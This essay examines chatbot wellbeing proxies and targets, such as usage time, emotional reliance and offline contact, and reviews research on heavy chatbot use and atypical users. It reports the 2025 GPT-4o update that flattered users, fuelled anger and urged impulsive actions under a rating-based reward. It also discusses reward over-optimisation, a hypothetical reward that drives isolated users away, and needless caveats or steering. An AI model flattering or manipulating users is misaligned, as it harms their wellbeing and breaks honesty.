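# Chatbot wellbeing targets set for the average user, and the people they misjudge

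## Wellbeing proxies and the argument for using them

Most people turn to chatbots for help with a task, but some also use them for company or for advice about their private lives. The companies that make chatbots therefore have to ask whether they leave users better or worse off. Nobody can observe this directly, so companies and, increasingly, lawmakers rely on wellbeing proxies, which are measurable signs, such as hours of use or time with friends, that stand in for how well a person's life is going. A target is the value of a proxy that a company trains or tests a chatbot to reach, or that a regulator demands.

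Wellbeing targets usually favor less time with the chatbot, less emotional attachment to it and more time with other people. These are sensible signs for many users, but they are based on a typical user and may mislead when the user is an isolated older person, a disabled person who can rarely leave home, an autistic person or someone in mourning. An atypical user is someone for whom a proxy relates to wellbeing differently than it does for most users. The term does not imply a diagnosis or that heavy use is good for such people. Someone with few other ties may have both more to gain and more to lose from a chatbot than most users.

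### How a reward shapes a chatbot

To build a chatbot, developers first train a language model to predict the next words in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. They then tune it on examples of good answers. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system gives each answer a score called the reward, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training of the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, in these terms. OpenAI combines many weighted reward signals, which take into account whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it.

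Part of the reward usually comes from human judgments. Lambert (2026) describes the standard method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers collect people's preferences between answers, train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then optimise the chatbot against the predictions. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the answers stop improving. Developers limit the damage with regularisation, which typically penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

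Developers have to use proxies for wellbeing because training needs a score for each answer soon after the model writes it, and wellbeing can't be measured that quickly. The effect of a year of late-night conversations on someone's loneliness takes months to appear and can't be traced to any single answer. Most of the relevant facts also lie outside the conversation. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about its public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI concedes that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation. Researchers can ask people how their lives are going, but few users fill in wellbeing questionnaires, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

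Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, states that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people use it as a target. A proxy that tracked wellbeing can stop doing so once a company trains a model to optimize it.

OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal seemed reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company's early explanation was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably added to the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had released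 the update even though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked it.

OpenAI released several changes together, so the episode does not show that the ratings were the cause. It is still a clear case of a company releasing a worse model because it scored well. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily in future. Long-term satisfaction is closer to wellbeing than a tap on a button, but it is also a proxy, because people can be satisfied with a habit that does them no good.

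### Time spent and return visits

Online services have long treated time spent as a mark of success. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about how long they stay, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Its examples include understanding lab results and rehearsing a hard conversation with a boss. These tasks have an end, and a good assistant helps people reach it sooner. The reasoning applies less well to someone who comes for the conversation itself, because they have no task to complete.

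OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to a useful product. This is consistent with the preference for less time spent if the ideal user makes many short visits. The two measures conflict for a widower who talks to ChatGPT for an hour every evening, because his long sessions count against the product while his daily return counts in its favour. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to interpret return visits favourably, since they are linked to income: it expects that a user it has helped will want to subscribe for the long term.

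The Model Spec's wording is more careful. According to OpenAI's March 2026 summary, the company intends to optimise answers for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The term "non-beneficial" implies that some long use is good for people, but it doesn't specify how to tell which use that is.

### Emotional reliance and offline contact

When OpenAI explained the GPT-4o failure in May 2025, it acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. In October, the company announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. It works from what it calls a taxonomy, a detailed guide to good and bad replies in one kind of sensitive conversation. The taxonomy for emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from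 concerning patterns of use. Its leading example of the latter is a user who shows potential signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" to the detriment of relationships with real people, wellbeing or obligations.

That definition requires attachment to be both strong and harmful to the person. It is sensible but hard to apply, because anyone grading a transcript has to infer the harm from what the user happens to write. Someone with no relationships to neglect may write much the same things as someone who is neglecting theirs.

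OpenAI's test for emotional reliance scores the model's replies, not the user's state. It uses more than 1,000 difficult conversations that indicate such reliance, and automated graders check the replies against OpenAI's policy. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 complied in 50% of cases and the October version in 97%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the scores as 0.507 and 0.976 (a system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model). OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

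Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o in a sample of 507 found 42% fewer undesired answers, a smaller improvement than the drop of about 95% in the failure rate on the automated test. The starting points differ, so the gap between these figures proves little by itself. A better reason for caution about the automated score is that OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance, so the model may score high mainly because it has learned the taxonomy.

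The clinicians also disagreed with one another. Across the tests on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, they gave the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. A score of 97% is therefore best read as agreement with a written policy that settles the disputed cases one way.

OpenAI teaches its models to encourage real-world connection when a conversation suggests emotional reliance. Its published example is a reply to a user who prefers talking to AI. The company also revised the Model Spec to make explicit that a model should support and respect users' real-world relationships. OpenAI's October figures cover the model's replies and do not show whether the people who received them then spent more time with other people.

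### How the tests stand in 2026

OpenAI has since made the test harder. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a version in which a simulated user carries on a long conversation that changes with each reply, and graders check every reply instead of only the last. The scores for emotional reliance rose from 0.857 for GPT-5.1 to 0.953 for GPT-5.2 and 0.985 for GPT-5.4, then fell to 0.915 for GPT-5.5 and recovered to 0.953 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of July 2026.

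OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the flagship that followed in September, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, while two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did about as well as their predecessors. The card also reports a check for the opposite fault, refusing harmless requests or adding needless and judgmental caveats. That check covers safety behaviour in general, and there is no equivalent specific to the emotional reliance score. Under OpenAI's definition of the metric, a reply fails if it breaks the policy, so a reply that needlessly steers a contented user towards other people would presumably pass.

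The choice of test material also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports two versions of the test for a pair of voice models. On spoken prompts that OpenAI generated from its own policies, the larger new model scored 0.91, against 0.72 for its predecessor. On prompts taken from real voice conversations, it scored 0.82 against 0.88, a fall that was not statistically significant. OpenAI notes that real conversations tend to have longer histories and more ambiguous context, and that strong results on constructed cases may not carry over to them. One would also expect to find many atypical users in long, ambiguous conversations. For such reasons, OpenAI measures live traffic too. Its card for GPT-5.1 describes the offline tests as closer to a worst case and the online measurements as a way to catch shifts in how people behave.

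### Rewards, tests and product rules

A proxy can serve as a training reward, a test or a product rule, and a criticism of one use may not apply to another. A reward changes the model, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. A test matters when someone acts on the result, for instance by delaying a release. A product rule changes what people see on the screen, regardless of how the model behaves. Goodhart's law applies to all three uses, but most strongly to rewards. OpenAI's publications describe the following uses.

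| Proxy | Training | Test or measurement | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | No documented reward for shorter use | Usage patterns in small trials before release | Break reminders in long sessions |
| Return visits | No documented use | Daily, weekly and monthly returns | No documented use |
| Emotional reliance | Taxonomy guides training; no documented use of the test score as a reward | Standard safety test since October 2025 | Transfer of sensitive conversations to safer models |
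| Offline contact | Model learns to encourage it | Indirectly, through the emotional reliance test | No documented use |

The training column is the hardest to fill in. OpenAI says it considers agreement with the Model Spec when it defines reward signals, and under the Model Spec, models should respect real-world relationships. There is therefore probably some reward for pointing people towards others, but OpenAI has not published the signal or its weight. The evidence is firmer for users under 18, because OpenAI built stricter limits on their emotional reliance into the later training of Astra. It also wants models to avoid encouraging exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

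### The argument in five premises

OpenAI does not claim that less use is better for everybody. It writes "often" and "non-beneficial", and it treats the meaning of healthy use as a matter for further work: in October 2025 OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to help define it. A uniform target drops those qualifications. A company or regulator that wants less use and more offline company from every user needs something like this argument:

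1. Heavier use of a chatbot lowers wellbeing on average.
2. The effect has the same sign for nearly everyone.
3. What replaces the use is better for the person.
4. A given score on the proxy means the same in everyone.
5. Whoever judges the score reads it over the right period.

The next five sections test these premises in order.

The average effect of chatbot use is the mean change in wellbeing that a change in use causes across all users. Finding that heavy users are lonelier does not establish such an effect, because loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more. The individual effect is the change in wellbeing that the same change in use causes in one person. Even a well-established average does not determine it, so some people may benefit from a change that is harmful on average.

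The premise about replacement concerns displacement, in which chatbot use takes the place of something else the person would have done. An hour away from the chatbot might go to a friend, but it might also go to television, in which case the target has reduced use without adding any company. The premise about scores requires measurement equivalence, which means that a given questionnaire score has the same meaning in different groups. Signs that do not come from questionnaires can also vary in meaning. Three hours of conversation a day may be a retreat from other people for one person and a workable way of communicating for another. Timing can also mislead, since heavy use in the month after a death may look alarming but turn out to be a passing comfort, or look like comfort but become dependence.

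Some supporters of a uniform target don't need all five premises in full. A legislature that cares only about total wellbeing can accept that some people lose if the gains to the rest are larger. A company that tells each user that shorter sessions are for their own good cannot accept this, because it is making a claim about that person. Supporters can also make a more modest case by granting that people differ but arguing that a company cannot reliably tell from a conversation which users are the exceptions. On that view, a rough target for everyone may do less harm than a confident guess about each person, and the case for it depends on how many people the target misjudges and how badly.

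## What studies of heavy use show on average

The first premise is that heavier chatbot use lowers wellbeing on average. To test this causal claim directly, researchers would randomly assign people to different amounts of use, including none, and compare the groups some months later. Without random assignment, a link between heavy use and loneliness may exist because loneliness leads to heavy use, or because something else, such as a divorce, raises both. Each of the main studies comes close to the ideal experiment in one respect but falls short in another.

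### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two linked studies of ChatGPT, one of ordinary users and one a controlled trial. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), compared two groups who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation. Power users were those who, on at least one day, had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages. The control group was a random sample of voice users. The researchers used a language model to check more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness or affection, and they received 4,076 replies to a short survey, 1,743 of them from power users.

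The two groups gave similar survey answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than face-to-face conversation, but these were minority views in both groups. Their conversations differed more, and some signs of emotional use, such as pet names, appeared more than twice as often among power users. Even so, a few people accounted for much of the emotional use. Among about 6,000 power users studied more closely, most rarely or never showed most of the signs, while a few showed some signs in more than half their conversations.

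These results describe who uses ChatGPT emotionally, but they can't show how that use affects people. Phang and colleagues tracked power users over three months and found a small group whose emotional use kept rising, but could not tell whether the model or events in these people's lives had caused the rise. The survey also had a selection problem because it was an optional pop-up on ChatGPT's website.

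*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants received a ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days in return for $100. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three tasks (discussing personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked), making nine groups of about 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, contact with family and friends from 0 to 5, and problematic use and emotional dependence each from 1 to 5. Emotional dependence meant distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

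Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues warn against attributing either change to ChatGPT. Every group used a chatbot, so the study cannot show how participants would have fared without one, and holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Supporters of the first premise cite a difference within the sample. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and less sociable than people who had started at the same level but used it less. A regression coefficient shows how much an outcome differs with one factor when the other factors are held fixed. The coefficients for daily time were 0.03 for loneliness, -0.05 for socialising, 0.10 for emotional dependence and 0.04 for problematic use, and all four were very unlikely to be due to chance. Loneliness at the start had a coefficient of 0.88, so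 most people finished the month about as lonely, relative to everyone else, as they had begun it.

The researchers assigned the chatbot and the task at random, but participants chose how long to chat. The link between longer use and loneliness is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Adjusting for loneliness at the start accounts for one kind of reverse causation, in which people who were already lonely talked more, but not for changes during the month. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and be lonelier in the fourth, without either causing the other.

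The random assignment changed daily use slightly. People with the text version averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one. These differences don't isolate the effect of extra time, because voice and text also differ in other ways. At equal amounts of use, people in the voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than people in the text group, but this advantage faded as daily use rose.

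The trial also included little use that most people would call heavy. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the paid minimum, and the most active participant averaged just under 28 minutes. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time, the top tenths showed a significant fall in socialising and significant rises in dependence and problematic use. They do not list a significant change in loneliness for those groups. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening is far outside the range the trial observed, and the harm at that level could be much greater than the trial suggests or could follow a different pattern.

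### The Character.AI survey

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including friends, mentors and romantic partners. Its users are more likely than ChatGPT's to want some kind of relationship, so a study of them comes closer to the use that worries companies and lawmakers. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 244 also donated their chat histories. The researchers measured wellbeing as the average answer to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

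In both analyses of the full sample, more intense chatbot use went with higher wellbeing, with coefficients of 0.26 and 0.29. The link disappeared in the smaller group that donated chats. The intensity score combines time per day and the number of chatbots used with questions about emotional connection and the place of chatbots in daily life. People who enjoy a hobby and feel proud of it would score high on a similar scale about that hobby. Still, a company that used the score as a proxy for harm would have been wrong about the average user in this sample.

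The purpose of use mattered more. The 11.8% of participants who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots had wellbeing 0.47 points lower than other users, a gap as large as the one between single people and people in relationships in the same analysis. The result held up, with smaller coefficients, when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their favourite chatbot (-0.32) or from the donated chats (-0.27).

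Zhang and colleagues also report that more intense companionship use went with lower wellbeing, but their coefficients show only that companionship users lacked the rise in wellbeing seen among other users. Among people with other motives, each unit of intensity was associated with a 0.29 rise in wellbeing. Among those who came mainly for companionship, the slope was 0.30 lower, so their wellbeing hardly varied with intensity. The difference in slopes disappeared when the researchers identified companionship users from people's descriptions instead of their stated motive.

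A single survey can't show whether low wellbeing or companionship use came first, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. But their data include signs that people's circumstances lead them to use chatbots for companionship. The survey asked people how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. Those with fewer were more likely to want companionship from chatbots and more willing to tell them personal things, though they did not use chatbots more intensely. Part of the low wellbeing among companionship users could therefore predate their chatbot use.

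### What the versions claim about people with few friends

The Character.AI study is often the first evidence people cite on isolated users, and its claims about them have changed between versions. In the 2025 preprint, Zhang and colleagues wrote that using chatbots for companionship predicted lower wellbeing most strongly among people with limited support offline. They suggested that AI companions might make such people more vulnerable.

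Their May 2026 revision is more cautious. They found no evidence that companionship use offset the lower wellbeing that goes with having few confidants, and they added that intensive use might weaken the benefits people usually get from their relationships with others.

The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. According to *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, a news article from Stanford, the researchers' university, intense use among people with small social networks was associated with poor wellbeing, most strongly when companionship was their main motive. The summary at the top of the article goes further, saying that people with few offline ties felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they did not measure loneliness before and after chatbot use.

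If companionship use fails to offset isolation, an isolated person who uses a chatbot for company is no better off than one who doesn't. If it adds to the harm of isolation, that person is worse off. A usage limit would protect people only in the second case.

If intensive use weakens the benefit of having friends, as the revision suggests, people with many friends lose the most from it, because people without confidants have no such benefit to lose. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that intensive use is worst for isolated people. The survey gives good reason to doubt that chatbots make up for a lack of friends, but it doesn't settle whether heavy use leaves friendless people worse off than they would be without it.

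### Following the same people for a year

Researchers can learn more about the order of events by surveying the same people twice. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They point out that earlier work had relied largely on single surveys and short studies, including a 2025 trial by Guingrich and Graziano.

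Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later, after the researchers controlled for initial wellbeing and later use. The coefficient for intensity was -0.03, which could easily be due to chance, and the results for companionship and for sharing personal information were similar. The researchers did find an indirect link. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and people who used them intensively a year later had lower wellbeing at that point. Multiplying the coefficients for these two steps gives an indirect effect of -0.03 for intensity and -0.02 for each of the other two measures.

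These numbers are small. They are in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another. In the 2026 revision of their earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues set 0.10 as the smallest effect worth looking for. That threshold is a little harsh here, because indirect effects are products of fractions and so tend to be small. Still, these figures give no evidence that a typical heavy user's wellbeing collapses within a year.

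The same paper contains the best evidence so far for displacement, the idea that chatbots harm people by taking time away from friends and family. People who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with others in person (a coefficient of -0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. After the researchers controlled for in-person contact, the remaining link between use and wellbeing was no longer significant. But they measured in-person contact only at the follow-up, so they can't show that it fell after people began to use chatbots more. The same pattern could appear if people used chatbots more because their friends had moved away.

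Reverse causation also remains possible in the first analysis. The link between use and lower wellbeing comes from measurements taken in the same survey, and the equation that predicts later use does not include earlier wellbeing, so the researchers did not test whether unhappy people went on to use chatbots more.

Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left Prolific. Those with higher wellbeing and those with more intense use were less likely to come back. If many of the missing people were contented heavy users, the remaining sample makes heavy use look worse than it is. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but they note that the correction can't remove bias from factors they didn't observe.

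Folk and Dunn followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months to study how loneliness and chatbot use affect each other (*Psychological Science*, 2026). *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this use may in turn deepen their loneliness over time. If both are true, a simple comparison of heavy and light users exaggerates the harm, since part of the gap comes from lonely people choosing to use chatbots. Supporters of limits can fairly reply that less use might still help even people who were lonely first, because it would interrupt the cycle. An experiment would strengthen their case, because outside events could have affected both loneliness and use during the year of observation.

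Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes similar mixed results from a study that used quasi-experiments, which compare groups not formed at random. Aledavood comments there that the effects depend heavily on context, and warns users not to assume that what feels good now will help in the long term.

### Changing the model instead of the hours

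The strongest evidence on cause comes from researchers who varied how the chatbot behaved. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had its own experiences and shows an interest in getting closer to the user. Adding the pattern to the model's activity made it warmer, and subtracting it made it colder. The team could therefore set the warmth at five levels, and participants could not easily undo the setting by asking the model to behave differently.

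In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or public policy. In a second trial, 1,506 other people from the same pool had only one conversation and were given a questionnaire a month later. Nearly nine in ten people completed each trial, a far higher rate than in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

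People given warm versions of the model became more attached than people given cold ones. On scales from 0 to 100, they scored 10 points higher on feeling understood and 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended. They also relied on the model somewhat more, for example by acting on its advice, and were slightly more comfortable telling it personal things. People were randomly assigned a version, so prior loneliness can't explain these differences. Attachment was highest at moderate warmth, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already moderately warm.

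In the first session, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points, but by the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4. Sadness at the end of conversations rose, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. The shrinking advantage is also a reason for caution about rewards based on user ratings, because someone who rates a warm reply early on is likely to overestimate how much they will like such replies after a month.

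In the trial, four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that chatbots relieve loneliness in the general population, and it deserves more weight than a correlation from a survey. But it is not evidence of harm, which the first premise requires. The trial also kept conversation time within narrow limits, so it tested a warmer model and a month of short conversations, not heavy use. A company could use these results to argue for less relationship-seeking models, but they are much weaker grounds for sending people away after an hour.

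### Who was missing

These averages describe samples that included few of the people whom a uniform target is most likely to misjudge. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the mean age was about 40 and nearly half of the participants had full-time jobs. In the 2025 Character.AI survey, 6.8% of respondents were over 50. The follow-up study began with participants as old as 90, but those who returned were at most 66, and half of them were 26 or younger.

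The two Character.AI papers describe participants by age, gender, relationship status and time on the service, so readers can't tell how many were disabled or had recently lost someone. The recruitment method makes large numbers unlikely. Severe illness or recent grief often takes away the energy and routine needed to join a research website, answer long questionnaires and, in some studies, return every day for a month. Donating chats from Character.AI also required a browser extension and some technical skill.

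Kirk and colleagues' sample represented age better because they matched it to the UK census. But a sample can match the census on broad characteristics and still include very few people who are housebound or grieving. Even if it included them in proportion to their share of the population, they would barely change the average.

Their absence could bias the average in either direction. The studies understate the benefits of heavy use if it helps people who have no other company, and understate the harm if people with few ties are the most easily drawn into dependence. The Character.AI study found no sign of a benefit for people with few confidants, but most of its participants were young adults, for whom a small circle of friends may have different causes and consequences than for a widow of 85.

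### What the first premise can bear

The evidence for the premise is strongest for emotional dependence and for companionship use. Longer daily use was associated with more dependence in the OpenAI and MIT trial, and Kirk and colleagues showed experimentally that a warmer model increases attachment. In the Character.AI survey, companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing however the researchers measured it. Part of that link is probably because some people were already unhappy, but the possible cycle in Folk and Dunn's study is a reason to take the rest seriously.

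The evidence on hours of use alone is much weaker. The trial linked more minutes of use to slightly greater loneliness, over a range that ended below half an hour a day. The Character.AI survey linked more intense use to higher wellbeing, and the year-long follow-up found no direct effect of earlier intensity. None of these studies measured what happens when heavy users cut down, as a time limit would require.

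A company therefore has good reason to look more closely at long, companionship-seeking use, and to avoid building models that foster attachment for its own sake. The studies don't support a fixed number of hours above which the average user suffers. Supporters of a uniform target can still argue for precaution, since a harm that builds over several years would not have shown up yet. That argument relies on a possible harm that nobody has measured, and it depends on the assumption that cutting use does little damage.

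## Why an average effect can be wrong for one person

Suppose researchers ran the missing experiment and found that heavy users feel better, on average, after cutting down. To justify telling every user to cut down for their own good, a company would still need the second premise, that the effect goes in the same direction for nearly everyone. The average effect can be positive even if a sizeable group is worse off, and it can be close to zero even if some people benefit and others are seriously harmed.

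### How an average hides a loss

An individual effect compares how the same person would fare with less use and with their usual use. Nobody can observe both, because the person either cuts down or doesn't, so researchers estimate averages instead. If users fall into groups whose members respond alike, the average effect is the sum of each group's share of users times the effect in that group:

average effect = (share of group 1 × effect in group 1) + (share of group 2 × effect in group 2) + …

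In an invented example, cutting chatbot use by an hour a day raises wellbeing by 0.2 points for 95% of users and lowers it by 1.0 point for the other 5%. The average effect is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × (−1.0) = 0.19 − 0.05 = +0.14.

A company that looked only at the average would approve the change. Among a million users, 950,000 would each gain 0.2 points and 50,000 would each lose a full point. The average effect would stay positive until the loss for each person in the minority reached 3.8 points, so it is a poor indicator of how badly those people are doing.

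A well-run trial could also miss the people harmed by cutting down. Suppose wellbeing has a standard deviation of one point, and the effect of cutting down is unrelated to how well people felt at the start. Among people who cut down, the harmed minority would then raise the standard deviation from 1.00 to about 1.03, and a trial with a few hundred people in each group would probably not detect the difference. Researchers who suspected that isolated people respond differently could estimate the effect for that group separately, but only if they had recruited enough isolated people.

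*Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions* makes a similar criticism of psychological experiments in general. Psychologists often claim that participants judged one act worse than another but don't report how many did. Even when random assignment makes an average trustworthy, the average may not describe every participant.

In the invented example, the second premise is arguably true, since the effect goes in the same direction for 95% of users. But a company that told every user they would feel better with an hour less would be wrong about 50,000 people in every million.

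The same arithmetic supports concerns about heavy use. If an extra hour a day raised wellbeing by 0.1 points for 90% of users and lowered it by 0.9 points for the other 10%, the average effect would be zero. The year-long study of Character.AI users found no direct effect of earlier use on average, but some of those users could still have been seriously harmed.

### Why recognising the exceptions is not enough

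Whether a capable chatbot notices the exceptions and treats them differently depends on the reward. Suppose developers add a bonus to the reward for each hour by which a user's daily use falls, with the same bonus for every user. (OpenAI has not documented such a reward.) Suppose also that the model can tell with certainty which users belong to the harmed 5%.

The model's reply earns the same bonus whether the user who leaves an hour earlier is in the majority or the minority, so training makes such replies more likely with both. What the model has learned about a user only helps it choose a reply that will get that person to leave. A housebound woman might ignore a standard break reminder but close the app when the chatbot mentions that her sister would love a call, so a model that knows her well could do her more harm than one that doesn't.

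Use really does fall, as the developers intended, so this is not a case of gaming. The problem is that the reward favours shorter conversations with everyone. If the developers reversed the bonus for the minority, the model's knowledge would start to matter, because shorter conversations with those users would score lower. The majority would cut down and gain 0.2 points, the minority would carry on as before, and the average effect would rise from 0.14 to 0.19 with nobody worse off.

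Real rewards combine many signals, and some of them could offset the bonus. Users who hate being sent away might give a thumbs-down to replies that do so. People who grade answers for training might mark down a reply that sends someone off to see friends when the conversation shows they have none. Such judgments would make the reward differ between users, but only where graders can see how users differ and the company's written policy lets them act on it.

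### Adolescents and social media

Much of the research on whether real people differ in this way concerns social media. The studies of adolescents show that the correlation between use and mood differs from person to person. The chatbot studies compare types of user or report what users believe the chatbot did to them. None of the studies described below randomly assigned people to different amounts of use, so they don't establish that cutting down helps one person and harms another.

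In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) followed 63 Dutch adolescents aged 14 and 15 for a week. Six times a day, they reported how happy they felt and how long they had used services such as Instagram and WhatsApp in the past hour. The researchers distinguished active use, such as sending messages, from passive use, such as reading messages or looking at other people's posts.

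On average, the adolescents were no more or less happy at moments when they had used social media passively. But 46% of them tended to feel better at those moments, 10% tended to feel worse, and 44% showed little or no difference (a correlation between −0.10 and 0.10). The individual correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.68. A policy based on the average would have treated all of them as unaffected.

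The result is less clear for time limits. Adolescents differed in how their happiness was linked to whether they had used social media passively at all. When they had used it, the link between happiness and total time did not differ detectably between them. The link did differ for time spent looking at other people's Instagram posts, where 17% felt better with more time and 9% felt worse.

The percentages are also uncertain. Each adolescent answered about 35 surveys, and a correlation based on 35 answers can easily be off by more than 0.1. If every adolescent had a true correlation of +0.10, roughly one in eight would still show a raw correlation below −0.10 by chance. Beyens and colleagues found more variation between adolescents than chance would explain, so some of the difference is probably real, but the 10% is not a reliable count of adolescents whom social media harms. Vuorre, Johannes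 and Przybylski (2025) object in *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research* that this line of research does not estimate such proportions properly and cannot support conclusions about individuals.

*Changing or stable?* (Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues, 2024), a later study by several of the same researchers, tested whether a person's pattern lasts. It followed 297 adolescents for three weeks in late 2019 and another three weeks in June 2020. Each adolescent's average happiness was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two periods. The estimated effect of social media on their happiness was not stable, with a correlation of 0.11, which could be due to chance. Using a cut-off of 0.05, the study found a negative effect both times for only 3% of adolescents and a positive effect both times for 6%. Another 40% stayed close to zero, and the other 51%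 changed category.

The effects may really have changed, since a Covid lockdown fell between the two periods and adolescents' friendships can change a great deal in six months. In that case, a company that identified the users harmed by social media in November would be wrong about many of them by June. Or the estimates may have been too noisy to repeat, and lasting differences between adolescents may be small, which would favour the second premise. Pouwels and colleagues warn that measurement error and a change in how they asked about use could each make the effects look less stable than they are.

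In an exploratory analysis, they also found that adolescents with lower wellbeing in the first period tended to have more positive effects in the second. They suggest that online contact may suit people who find meeting in person stressful. This would be encouraging for some atypical users if it applied to chatbots, but social media mostly connects adolescents with other people, which a chatbot doesn't do.

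### From groups to individuals

The problem extends well beyond media research. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, compared correlations across people with correlations within one person over time, in six samples of people measured repeatedly. The two match only if the process is ergodic, which requires people to follow the same pattern and the pattern to stay the same over time. Fisher and colleagues argue that human psychology rarely meets these conditions, and they found up to four times as much variation among individuals as the group data suggested.

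*Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes results in which people who were more fearful than others also avoided more, as one would expect. But the pattern within individuals varied, and a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid.

The finding that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users does not imply that a given person is lonelier on days of heavy use. Even a correlation within one person's data, like a correlation across people, can have the opposite sign from the effect of chatbot use. Someone who turns to a chatbot on bad evenings and feels slightly better for it will still be lonelier on days of heavy use, because the bad evenings lead to the use.

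### Types of chatbot user

In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) looked for types of user in a survey of 467 British and American adults who talked to text-based AI for social purposes. Most used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, for an average of 5.5 hours a week. The researchers applied latent profile analysis, which groups people by their pattern of answers, to five measures: practical motives, how enriching the exchanges felt, how close the exchanges felt, whether users thought the AI had feelings, and how far they saw it as part of themselves.

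The analysis produced five types. Users who treated the AI as an object (8.3% of the sample) were at one end, and "intimate-bonded" users (6.5%), who scored highest on all five measures, were at the other. The bonded users were the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.05 for those who treated the AI as an object. Weekly hours of use had no statistically significant link with loneliness, though the estimate was in the direction of more loneliness with more use.

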